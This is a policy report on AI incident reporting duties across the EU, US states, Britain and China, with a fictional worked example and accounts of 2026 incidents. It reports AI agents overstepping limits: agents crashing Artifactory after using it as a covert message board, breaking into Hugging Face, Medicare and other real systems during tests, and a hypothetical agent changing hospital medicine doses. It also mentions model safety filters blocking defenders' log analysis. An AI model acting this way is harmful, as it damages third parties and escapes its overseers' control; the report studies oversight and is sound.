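A company may be able to avoid some of this duplication because each law lets it comply by following an equivalent federal rule, if the state has designated one. New York still requires a copy of each federal report.

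From January 2027, New York and Illinois will also require large developers to name a point of contact and two substitutes. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* makes that person responsible for receiving inquiries from the new office or other government bodies. Neither law requires the contact to send incident reports, so a company could comply with both and still have a contact who knows nothing about an incident it has just reported.

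### General duties that an AI incident can trigger

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a *controller*, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data, to report a personal data breach within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. The controller must also tell the people concerned if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. If an AI agent copies a hospital's patient records, the controller is normally the hospital. An AI company that was already handling the data for the hospital, as a *processor*, would have to tell the hospital without undue delay. This duty would not apply to a company that had no such role and whose agent broke in. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the reporting deadline to 96 hours and requiring reports only for high-risk breaches.

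NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive, also puts the duty on the organisation that suffers the incident. It covers sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing. An AI developer may be covered if it also provides a listed service, but developing AI isn't enough on its own. Organisations must report significant incidents, meaning those that have caused, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the organisation, or considerable damage to other people. They send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of the notification. Because NIS2 is a directive, each EU country passes its own version and chooses its own authority.

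The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed by the US Congress in 2022, would require covered organisations to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. These duties don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA proposed a rule in 2024, then postponed the final version from October 2025 to May 2026. A company should check whether the rule is in force before relying on the 72-hour figure. The proposed rule concerned incidents that a covered organisation experiences itself, so it would fit an attack on an AI company better than an attack by the company's agent on somebody else.

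### When does a company know?

In an investigation, an engineer typically notices something odd in a log, colleagues confirm what happened, and lawyers later decide whether it meets a legal definition. The laws differ on when in this process the reporting clock starts.

**Reasonable belief** starts the clock earliest. In Illinois, the 72 hours run from when the developer learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. This is an objective test, so the clock can start even if nobody has concluded from those facts that there was an incident. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) contains the same wording but offers an alternative, 72 hours from a "determination" that an incident has occurred, and doesn't specify that the earlier date applies. A court would probably reject a developer's claim that it can wait for its lawyers' determination,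 because the words about reasonable belief would then have almost no effect.

California's term, **discovering**, is less clear because SB 53 doesn't define it. It could mean finding the event or realising that the event is a critical safety incident. The first reading seems more natural because a company must report within 15 days of discovering the incident, not of classifying it. The difference will matter less often than in New York because the deadline is longer.

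**Becoming aware**, the usual European term, comes with the most guidance, though that guidance concerns personal data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained in *Guidelines 9/2022 on Personal Data Breach Notification* (2023) that a controller is aware when it has a "reasonable degree of certainty" that a security incident has compromised personal data. If someone reports a possible breach, the controller may investigate briefly to find out whether one occurred, and it doesn't count as aware during that time. But it must begin investigating promptly, and the clock starts once it is reasonably certain, even if it hasn't finished a full investigation or agreed on a press statement.

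Under the EU code, the clock starts when a company becomes aware of its *model's involvement* in an incident. A developer that reads its own agent's logs will usually learn of the incident and the involvement together. But if a customer uses the model to attack a power station, the developer may read about the attack in the news weeks before it learns that its model was used. Under Article 73, the provider's deadline sometimes runs from when the *deployer*, the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, which may be before the provider knows about it.

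This leaves open whether one engineer's knowledge counts as the company's. The usual legal answer is *imputed knowledge*, which treats an organisation as knowing what certain people in it know. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a company generally knows a fact if an employee knows it and it is material to that employee's duties. The main exception is for employees who act against the company purely for their own or someone else's purposes. The clock would probably start when an engineer whose job is to review AI agents' behaviour learns of an incident, but probably not when a salesperson overhears her discussing it.

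The Privy Council, then New Zealand's highest court, considered a very similar problem in *Meridian Global Funds Management Asia v Securities Commission* (1995). Two senior investment managers had used Meridian's money to buy a large stake in a listed company without telling the board. The law required an investor to disclose such a stake as soon as it knew, or ought to have known, that it had one. The court decided that the managers' knowledge counted as the company's. If only the board's knowledge counted, companies would have an incentive to keep their boards inattentive. The same reasoning applies to an AI company whose lawyers want to delay hearing about an incident so that the reporting clock starts later.

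US health privacy rules treat an organisation as knowing of a breach once any member of its workforce, other than the person who committed it, knows of it or would have known with reasonable diligence. SB 53 has no such rule.

Regulators may allow some time for a matter to reach the right people. Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 in 2020 for reporting a breach late and documenting it poorly. On 26 December 2018, an outsider had reported a bug that made some private tweets public. Lawyers at the Irish company's American parent decided on 3 January to treat it as an incident, but staff forgot to add the data protection officer to the internal ticket. As a result, the Irish company didn't hear about it until 7 January, and it notified the commission the next day. The commission found that the company should have been aware by 3 January at the latest.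 It didn't excuse the delay caused by the internal mistake, but it also didn't insist on counting from the date of the outsider's report.

It is harder to tell whether automated alerts, like the two that OpenAI's security systems raised before the Hugging Face breach, count as knowledge. An alert that nobody reads probably doesn't count under agency law, which concerns what people know, but it might under a test of reasonable diligence. A law that counts only what people actually knew therefore rewards a company for ignoring its alerts, unless a separate rule requires the company to monitor its agents properly.

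OpenAI's safety plan uses broader definitions than the laws do, so staff have to check each incident against the legal criteria. External reporting is the last step in the company's framework, and if staff wait until then to check, a 72-hour deadline will often have passed.

### A worked example

Suppose that in March 2027 Larch, the fictional AI company, runs an internal test from California. Its agent uses an internal version of a model that Larch already sells in the EU, New York and Illinois. The agent gets into a hospital's computer system in Ghent, Belgium, copies patient records and changes several medicine doses. A patient suffers a serious injury, which the hospital blames on a typing error.

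On day 0, an engineer at Larch reads the agent's logs, which contain the hospital's note about the injury. She writes in Larch's incident log that the agent changed the dose and that other wrong doses are still in the system. On day 10, Larch's lawyers conclude that the event is reportable.

Larch has signed the EU code and earns more than $500 million a year. The table counts calendar days and ignores time zones. The hospital's clock starts when it becomes aware of the intrusion, so its rows are based on Larch telling it on day 0 or day 10.

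| Report | Sender | Recipient | Limit | Due if awareness is on day 0 | Due if awareness is on day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger, under all three state laws | Larch | Appropriate police or safety authority | 24 hours | Day 1 | Day 11 |
| New York incident report | Larch | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 13 |
| Illinois incident report | Larch | Emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 13 |
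| EU code, cybersecurity breach | Larch | AI Office, and national authorities as applicable | 5 days | Day 5 | Day 15 |
| EU code, serious harm to health | Larch | AI Office, and national authorities as applicable | 15 days | Day 15 | Day 25 |
| California incident report | Larch | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days | Day 15 | Day 25 |
| NIS2 early warning | Hospital | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 24 hours | Day 1 | Day 11 |
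| NIS2 notification | Hospital | Centre for Cybersecurity Belgium | 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 13 |
| GDPR notification | Hospital | Belgian Data Protection Authority | 72 hours | Day 3 | Day 13 |

If Larch files everything on day 10 and its lawyers' conclusion starts the clock, it meets every deadline. If the engineer's entry starts the clock, Larch is nine days late with the warning of imminent danger, seven days late in New York and Illinois, and five days late with the European report on the cybersecurity breach. It still has five days left for the California report and the European report on the patient's injury.

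Larch would probably lose the argument that the clock started on day 10. The engineer's job was to review agents' logs, and on day 0 she knew about the intrusion, the injury and the remaining danger. Little was left to check except how the law classified the incident. Larch's strongest argument rests on the word "determination" in New York's law, which has no equivalent in Illinois's.

The hospital meets its deadlines either way, because it can't report an intrusion it doesn't know about. But its patients may receive wrong doses for another ten days, which is far more serious than a late report. None of the four AI reporting regimes expressly requires Larch to tell the hospital. Under the 24-hour rule, Larch might contact the Belgian police, who might then call the hospital. Contacting an American police force would be less useful, and that force might not have jurisdiction.

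CIRCIA doesn't appear in the table because the hospital is in Belgium. Larch itself might have to report under a final CIRCIA rule if the episode also counted as a substantial incident on its own systems.

### What the laws leave out

The American laws cover internal models fairly well. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it is on sale. The report form also includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. Large developers must also send the states summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. But these summaries concern risks in general, and a company could leave out an intrusion it considered minor.

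European law is less clear. The code applies along the "entire model lifecycle" and treats versions of a model together, so it probably covers an internal version of a product on the European market. An entirely new model that a company has never offered in Europe is harder to classify. Another recital of the AI Act suggests that the rules shouldn't apply to a model that its developer uses purely for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights in the EU. An agent that reads patients' records in Ghent would affect those rights, but one that reads pumping data in California might not. OpenAI's systemic risk framework covers externally deployed models, but internal ones only "in some cases".

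Incidents without serious harm are the largest gap. The code defines a *near miss* as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. A signatory mentions near misses only if they are part of a pattern connected to a serious incident it is already reporting. If an agent gets into a hospital's system, finds the medicine records and leaves them alone, the states will probably receive no report, though the AI Office may receive one if the company considers the cybersecurity breach serious.

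If every strange action by an agent were reportable, officials might receive thousands of trivial reports and miss the important ones. But under the current thresholds, governments hear mostly about failures that have already hurt someone. In the Medicare case, there was no known harm to anyone, but the agent had shown that it could enter a government system without anyone there noticing. Officials would want to know that before a more harmful intrusion.

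Many countries have no specific duty to report AI incidents. Australia is still preparing one, and a Canadian bill that would have required companies to tell a minister about material harm from certain AI systems lapsed in January 2025. Foreign laws fill this gap only partly. The RAISE Act applies to models that a company develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York, even if the harm happens elsewhere. New York officials might therefore receive a report about an incident in Canberra before Australian officials do. They can pass reports to "other governmental entities", which might include foreign ones. California's equivalent provision lists only state bodies and the US federal government.

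### Did companies report the 2026 incidents?

Public statements don't show whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach, the wiki incident or the Medicare intrusion under the EU or Californian rules. According to The Next Web, 15 American states demanded that evidence about the Hugging Face breach be preserved, and California's attorney general was reportedly investigating. Neither step shows that OpenAI filed a report or that the law required one.

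The Hugging Face breach is the incident most likely to fall under the EU code's five-day deadline, because the code explicitly includes cyberattacks. OpenAI announced it quickly, but a public announcement doesn't replace a report to the AI Office. The case for requiring a report under SB 53 is weaker, since nobody was injured. It would depend on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, and on whether a test of hacking skills counts as one designed to elicit that deception.

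California's law keeps the reports confidential, so officials' silence is little evidence that none were filed. The state's emergency office must produce anonymised summaries from January 2027. The first may show whether the state received any reports in 2026, but it probably won't show who sent them.

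## How do governments organise the receipt of AI incident reports?

When California's emergency office receives a report, its officials have to decide who else in government should read it. If an AI agent breaks into a hospital's systems, for example, the incident concerns a health department, a cyber agency and perhaps the police, and the company may not have told any of them. Governments have given this work to very different offices, several of which existed before AI incidents became a concern.

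| Receiving office | What it receives | Who hears next | Can it demand a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Serious incidents involving the most capable general-purpose models | National authorities, as appropriate | Yes |
| EU market surveillance authorities | Serious incidents involving high-risk AI systems | European Commission, and rights bodies if the incident infringed rights | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply |
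| US testing centre, CAISSI | Test results and model access | Other federal departments | No |
| US cyber agency, CISA | Cyber incidents | Other federal agencies | Only under a final CIRCIA rule |
| California, New York and Illinois offices | Critical safety incidents | Other public bodies, if officials choose | Yes, in New York and Illinois from 2027 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Test results, and whatever companies volunteer | Its own department | No |
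| Cyberspace Administration of China | Cybersecurity incidents | Other authorities, depending on severity | Yes |

### Routing, copying and common forms

A *routing office* takes in every report, and its officials decide who else needs each one. Suppose Larch, the fictional AI company, writes to such an office about its agent's intrusion into the hospital in Ghent. A good official would call Belgium's cyber agency and the hospital's regulator within the hour, even if Larch had never heard of either. But if she files the report as a software problem, the other bodies won't know that they are missing a report, and Larch will believe that it has told the government.

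A *copying portal* replaces the official with software. Larch fills in one form, and the portal sends each authority the answers it is entitled to, all at once. This is faster, but it works only for cases the designers anticipated. If Larch ticks "no" for personal data because it hasn't finished checking, the data protection authority gets nothing, whereas an official who read the description might have alerted the authority anyway. The portal also stores details of many organisations' unfixed flaws in one place, which makes it attractive to attackers. An outage holds up everyone's reports.

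With *common forms*, the authorities stay separate but agree on definitions and questions, so Larch can write one account and send it to each of them. A breakdown at one authority doesn't affect the others. But Larch still has to know which authorities to notify, and any it forgets won't receive the report. Officials at each authority may also assume that someone else is handling the incident.

Governments can combine these designs. For example, a portal might use a common form, and an official might check where the software has sent each completed form.

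### The AI Office and 27 sets of national authorities

According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the AI Office supervises general-purpose models, AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, while national authorities supervise the rest. The AI Office would therefore be the main supervisor of OpenAI's ChatGPT, but a national authority would supervise a start-up's recruitment tool built on an OpenAI model.

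The office has sources of information besides companies' own reports. On 29 August 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about how companies monitor models already on the market. It also takes tips through a complaint tool and a whistleblower tool, which Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes as confidential. But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), and the five-day reporting deadline for companies is of little use if nobody is free to read the reports promptly.

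Under the AI Act, a national authority that learns of a serious incident must notify the Commission immediately. If the incident infringed fundamental rights, the authority must also inform the national bodies that protect those rights. The Act doesn't seem to contain an equally clear requirement for the AI Office to warn, say, a national cyber agency, so that would depend on the judgement of the office's staff.

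Article 70 of the Act also requires each country to make one of its market surveillance authorities a single point of contact. Its main purpose is to help governments communicate with each other. Bundesnetzagentur's *Single Point of Contact*, a page by Germany's network regulator, describes the German contact point as the sole contact for the Commission and for other countries' contact points. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* says that contact points also deal with the public. But a company that has to report a serious incident under Article 73 sends the report to the responsible market surveillance authority, which may not be the contact point.

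Companies may find it hard to work out which authority to report to. Ireland has given the job to 15 existing organisations, and France plans to involve 14, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*, which identifies only Poland and Lithuania as having chosen a single authority. The law firm CMS estimates the EU total in the title of its article, *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*. Most are presumably existing regulators of products that may contain AI, and a given company will deal with only a few. Countries have also chosen different kinds of bodies as contact points. Italy chose its cybersecurity agency, Latvia its consumer rights centre and Ireland a government minister, who was due to hand over to a new national AI office in August 2026.

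EU governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their contact points, and most missed the deadline. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list covered eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. The list still had eight in April, and three of those were awaiting final approval in their own countries.

The real number was slightly higher. In a table dated 17 June, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tracks how countries apply the Act, listed ten countries as having designated a contact point. Four of these (Denmark, Finland, Hungary and Malta) had been blank on the Commission's list in April, although Denmark's law had taken effect eight months earlier. A company relying on the Commission's list would have concluded that Denmark had no contact point.

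Sixteen governments had still not properly designated an authority to supervise the Act by November, according to the Greek Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Ευρώπη* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Six had chosen none, and ten had made only provisional decisions. Since a contact point has to be a market surveillance authority, this suggests that at most about 11 countries had a final contact point. But the six include Hungary, which had appointed a minister by decree, according to the Future of Life Institute. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, asked the Commission to take formal action against the late governments.

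Belgium is also one of the six. If it still has no authority in March 2027, when Larch's agent gets into the hospital in Ghent, Larch can report to the AI Office, but there will be no Belgian AI authority to copy in. The lack of a national authority will matter more once the postponed high-risk rules apply and national authorities become the main recipients of incident reports.

### Should Europe have one portal?

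European organisations often have to report the same cyber incident under several laws. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a portal called the *single entry point*, which ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would run. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* summarises the idea as "report once, share many". An organisation would submit one notification, and the portal would filter it and distribute the relevant parts, according to Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus and incident reporting*.

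The portal would cover the GDPR, NIS2 and four other laws, which deal with financial firms' digital resilience, critical organisations, electronic identification and the security of digital products. ENISA is already creating a reporting platform for the law on digital products and would build on it for the portal. The portal would not cover the AI Act, but in *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), the technology industry association DIGITALEUROPE asks for the Act to be added.

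In the Ghent example, the portal would have cut the number of reports only from nine to eight. Larch filed six and the hospital filed three, and the hospital could have combined its two 72-hour notifications, under NIS2 and the GDPR. Extending the portal to cover AI Act reports wouldn't have saved much more, because Larch's two European reports already go to the same office. A portal also couldn't merge Larch's report with the hospital's, because the two organisations know different things. But it could show officials that both reports concern the same intrusion, which might be more useful than the reduction in paperwork.

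In March 2026, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden objected to a single EU portal for reporting incidents, in the Council of the EU's *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026). Twelve days later the European Parliament published a briefing, which the law firm Alston & Bird read as a sign of "continued momentum" towards the portal. But the six governments represent well over half of the EU's population, more than enough to block a law in the Council, where national governments vote.

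They argued that a portal wouldn't solve the underlying problem, which is that the laws differ. They preferred to harmonise the notifications and set up an information point to help organisations find the right authority, according to one government's comments in a Council of the EU document. Several governments also worried the system would be too complex and might endanger information systems and national security, according to Agence Europe's *Trade secrets rules on cookies and reporting of cyber incidents*.

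The objection about differing laws is convincing. If six laws require different information, a security officer still has to provide all of it on a single form. The security objection is harder to judge. One European database would be a more valuable target for attackers than any of 27 national ones, but some of the national databases would probably have weaker protection, and governments may have other reasons for not wanting to share.

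The governments largely got what they wanted in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the negotiating position they agreed on 21 October. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that it would replace the single portal with an entry point in each country and an information point at EU level. The Council also wants common templates and clearer arrangements for cross-border incidents, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. Without such arrangements, a company with an incident in five countries might have to use five entry points.

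None of this is law yet. Negotiations can begin only when the European Parliament has agreed its position, and the Commission may still try to keep its portal. The cost of building and running either version is unclear.

### The United States

In the US federal government, the office that AI companies know best can't require incident reports. Another agency may soon be able to require some, but it focuses mainly on cybersecurity.

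CAISSI relies on voluntary agreements, so a developer can decline to answer its questions without being penalised by it. The centre would be well placed to explain an AI agent's strange behaviour to other agencies, but only if someone reports the behaviour to it.

CISA takes voluntary reports of cyber incidents. In January 2025 it published a playbook on how AI companies and their customers can share information about attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in them. The sender can attach a colour label that limits how far CISA may pass the information on, which makes it easier for a company's lawyers to agree to share it. But the playbook is about cybersecurity, so it is poorly suited to reporting an agent that deceives its developer without breaking into any system.

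If CISA's final rule under CIRCIA takes effect, the agency will have to share reports it receives with other relevant federal agencies within 24 hours. The act also comes close to a no-wrong-door rule by requiring a federal agency that receives a cyber incident report to send it to CISA within 24 hours. Unlike most reporting deadlines, these two apply to officials. Neither covers an AI incident that isn't a cyber incident.

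Incident reports sent to states may not reach any federal office. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from developers and the public, and it may pass them to the federal government but doesn't have to. Once the New York and Illinois laws also apply, a developer covered by all three will send similar reports to four state offices, and CISA may receive none of them.

Cybersecurity officials have already tried to measure this sort of duplication. CIRCIA created the Cyber Incident Reporting Council, a group of federal agencies under the Department of Homeland Security. In a September 2023 report to Congress, the council counted 45 federal cyber incident reporting requirements in effect, administered by 22 agencies, and seven more that had been proposed.

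No company has to follow all 52 requirements, because many apply to a single sector, such as banks, pipelines or defence contractors. A bank listed on a stock exchange may still have to tell its banking regulator, its investors and later CISA about one attack, with a different definition and deadline each time.

The council mainly recommended that agencies adopt, where practicable, its model definition of a reportable incident, model timeline and model form. It also suggested studying a single portal. Its recommendations could not bind the independent regulators that run some of the most important regimes. Two senators introduced a bill in 2024 to set up a committee that would harmonise federal cybersecurity rules, but the bill lapsed when that Congress ended. CISA's 2024 proposal would let a company skip its CIRCIA report if it had sent a substantially similar one to another agency that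 had an agreement to share it with CISA. That would reduce duplication, but it depends on the final rule, which has been delayed.

President Trump added another body on 4 October 2026. The Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. It has 120 days, until about 1 February 2027, to make its recommendations. In MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Clayton describes incident reporting as a central priority and says the Force is considering requiring developers to report incidents.

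He cited a case in which Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website while being tested between May and August. "We immediately told Anthropic, you need to get in there and assist," he said. His remark shows what he thinks a company should do once the government knows about an incident, but less about how the government is supposed to find out, which is harder.

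The Force doesn't appear to receive reports itself. Under its charter, it is to review how the government currently takes in reports of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and to recommend improvements "under existing authorities", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. That limit is hard to reconcile with Clayton's interest in mandatory reporting, since a general duty on AI developers would probably need a new law. The administration may extend the Force's work or transfer its functions to an agency, so companies can't yet know whom they will be dealing with in the spring.

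Andrew Ferguson, one of the Force's vice chairs, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which is investigating several AI companies. Clayton wants a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue with the industry, but a company's lawyers may advise against too much candour if notes of the conversations could reach Ferguson's investigators. CIRCIA addresses a similar worry by restricting how regulators may use reports companies send to CISA, and a mandatory AI reporting regime would probably need the same kind of protection.

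### Britain and China

Britain's AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. When the government set up the institute, it said the institute was not a regulator. A developer may tell the institute about an incident, hand over an agent's logs or let its researchers repeat the test that went wrong, and few officials elsewhere could make better use of this information. But the institute can't compel a developer to do any of this or fine one for failing to report an incident. It mainly does testing, an approach the UK was still refining in July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside Europe's lessons on AI safety as U.S. rules loom* (2026).

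British reporting duties mostly fall on the organisation that suffers an incident. It reports personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office and, if it runs an essential service, reports incidents to its sector regulator. The National Cyber Security Centre takes voluntary reports. An organisation can answer a few questions on a government web page to get a list of the bodies it should contact. This is roughly the information point that EU governments want. A government bill introduced in November 2025 would require organisations in certain sectors to notify their regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre at the same time. These arrangements work only if the victim notices the incident. If an AI agent gets into a museum's server and only the agent's developer knows, there is no guarantee that any British authority will be told.

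China's system is stricter about cyber incidents. Under rules in force since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure must report significant incidents to their sector's authority and the police, and most other network operators must report to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration. The rules also set time limits for the officials who receive the reports. For the most serious incidents at critical infrastructure, the sector's authority has half an hour to tell the national cyberspace and police authorities. In Australia, news of the Medicare intrusion took four days to get from the cyber agency to the prime minister's office.

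Outsiders can't easily check whether Chinese officials meet these limits. The rules concern harm to networks and data, so they might not apply to a model that deceived its developer without damaging a system.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

An AI agent can cross a border during a test, and no domestic system would automatically warn the other country. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House said the two countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's State Council announced the channel the next day but wrote "AI incidents", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House had said both leaders agreed to use the term "SI", as AFP reports in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

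The US and China agree that there will be a channel, but they use different terms for what it will cover. Neither has said much more about it publicly. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek report on the agreement, the White House gave no starting date and didn't specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would share. The channel is separate from the new dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Some news reports compared the channel to a nuclear hotline, but it was less developed than that comparison suggests.

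Nobody seems to have used the direct alert channel between the US and China. On 12 November, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* still described the governments as developing it, for serious incidents involving either country's models.

Experts disagree about how serious an incident should have to be before the US and China notify each other. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggests that a likely trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent did to a Chinese health portal what OpenAI's agent did to Australia's, the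 US would have to notify Beijing under Triolo's threshold but probably not under Chan's. A low threshold would give officials more practice, but they would also regularly have to admit intrusions to a rival that might suspect espionage.

Triolo also points out that both governments would first need to require their own major AI companies to report serious incidents. No federal law generally requires a developer to report such an intrusion, so the American government may not learn of one in time to tell China. China could well discover it first and call the American government.

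It isn't clear who in Washington would receive the reports. InfoCom reports that Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, focused on the channel in the meetings before the summit. Clayton runs the task force on AI, and CAISSI has the technical staff. Triolo thinks the work would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps at existing AI safety institutions. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. A channel that serves both purposes needs people who can read an agent's logs and can also reach a president at any hour.

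Even when two governments have a direct line, one may not answer. China's defence ministry declined a call from the US defence secretary after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) urge the two governments to get into the habit of talking before an emergency. They could start with small incidents or test messages, which would at least show whether anyone is monitoring the line.

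## How do AI companies notify each other and the organisations their systems affect?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the two companies worked out between themselves what had happened, partly by luck. OpenAI was investigating strange behaviour on its network, and Hugging Face was investigating an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin. For several days neither realised they were investigating the same agents.

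### The Hugging Face breach

OpenAI staff were the first to notice agents misbehaving. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff who looked into an alert on 27 June found agents using Artifactory, a program that stores software packages, as a message board. By 5 July agents had taken control of the program and crashed it, but the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the message board or its significance. OpenAI reported a flaw in Artifactory to its developer, JFrog, on 6 July and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. Agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, and between 11 and 13 July they compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems, a break-in that Hugging Face was the first to notice.

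| Date (July 2026) | Sender | Recipient | Message |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | OpenAI | JFrog | Artifactory has a security flaw |
| By 16 | Hugging Face | Law enforcement | Someone has broken into our systems |
| 16 | Hugging Face | The public | An AI agent did it, but we don't know which model |
| 17 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | As your customer, is our data affected? |
| 20 | OpenAI | Hugging Face | We have found some of your credentials |
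| 20 | Hugging Face | OpenAI | We have already replaced two of them, and your server's name is in our evidence |
| 21 | OpenAI | The public | Our models did it |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates OpenAI's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. Whichever date is right, the companies missed an opportunity to identify OpenAI as the source of the attack. OpenAI asked whether it was a victim, as any customer would, and apparently nobody at either company wondered whether it was the source. It isn't clear when Hugging Face found the name of OpenAI's server in its records. If it already had the name and had mentioned it, the companies might have made the connection three days earlier.

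On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel credentials that OpenAI's investigators had found in files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them because of the attack. Both companies had also found traces of the same account on that service.

Hugging Face had removed the intruder before it published, so the delay probably did it little further harm. The delay harmed OpenAI more, because its agents were still breaking into its own infrastructure on 19 July. When it announced the breach, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That was true of the activity on OpenAI's network, but readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had also discovered the attack on Hugging Face on its own.

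Hugging Face also needed help from AI companies before it knew that one of them was responsible. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of attack commands. Instead, the staff used an open-weight model, which they could run on their own computers. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller access to its models. A known emergency contact at the AI companies could have arranged that sooner, and the server's name might have come up in the conversation.

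OpenAI and Hugging Face seem to have cooperated well once they were in contact. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's later technical account, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions and compared them with its own platform's records, so it depended less on OpenAI's word than Services Australia did after the Medicare intrusion.

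Other organisations had to hear about the breach too. On 28 July OpenAI said that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services, and that it was notifying the services' owners. An account's user may be a different organisation from the service that hosts it, so a notice to the service helps the user only if somebody passes it on. For example, agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service. This was a serious breach for the customer, but Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

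In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI promised to clarify who makes certain decisions in misalignment incidents, including on "affected-party notifications where appropriate", but it set no deadline for such notices. Its security team had by then known about the Medicare intrusion for at least two weeks, and emailed Services Australia two weeks later.

### Who checked OpenAI's account?

OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, and METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. CrowdStrike worked with OpenAI's outside lawyers. American companies often hire investigators this way because it can help them withhold the investigators' work from plaintiffs, although courts don't always allow it.

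METR and Redwood published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who wrote it, say they spent a total of six days at OpenAI, received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general terms of the engagement. They say OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

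Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events from 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues describe that period as their main focus and exclude OpenAI's own investigation from their scope. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it was published. They provide good independent evidence of what the agents did, but they did not check who at OpenAI knew what, or when the company told Hugging Face. Much of the table above is based on OpenAI's account, which Hugging Face's first post supports in places.

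METR has since urged companies to let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and give them enough access to run the models involved, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. To answer this report's questions, a reviewer would also need the company's emails and incident tickets.

### The incidents at Anthropic, Meta and Google

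Anthropic says that OpenAI's public announcement on 21 July prompted it to search its own cybersecurity tests for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the search began on Thursday 23 July and by the next day had found three incidents among 141,006 test runs. In each, a Claude model had got into a real organisation's systems during an exercise that was supposed to be a simulation. Anthropic tried to notify the three organisations on Monday 27 July, but had not yet reached one of them when it published its findings on Thursday 30 July.

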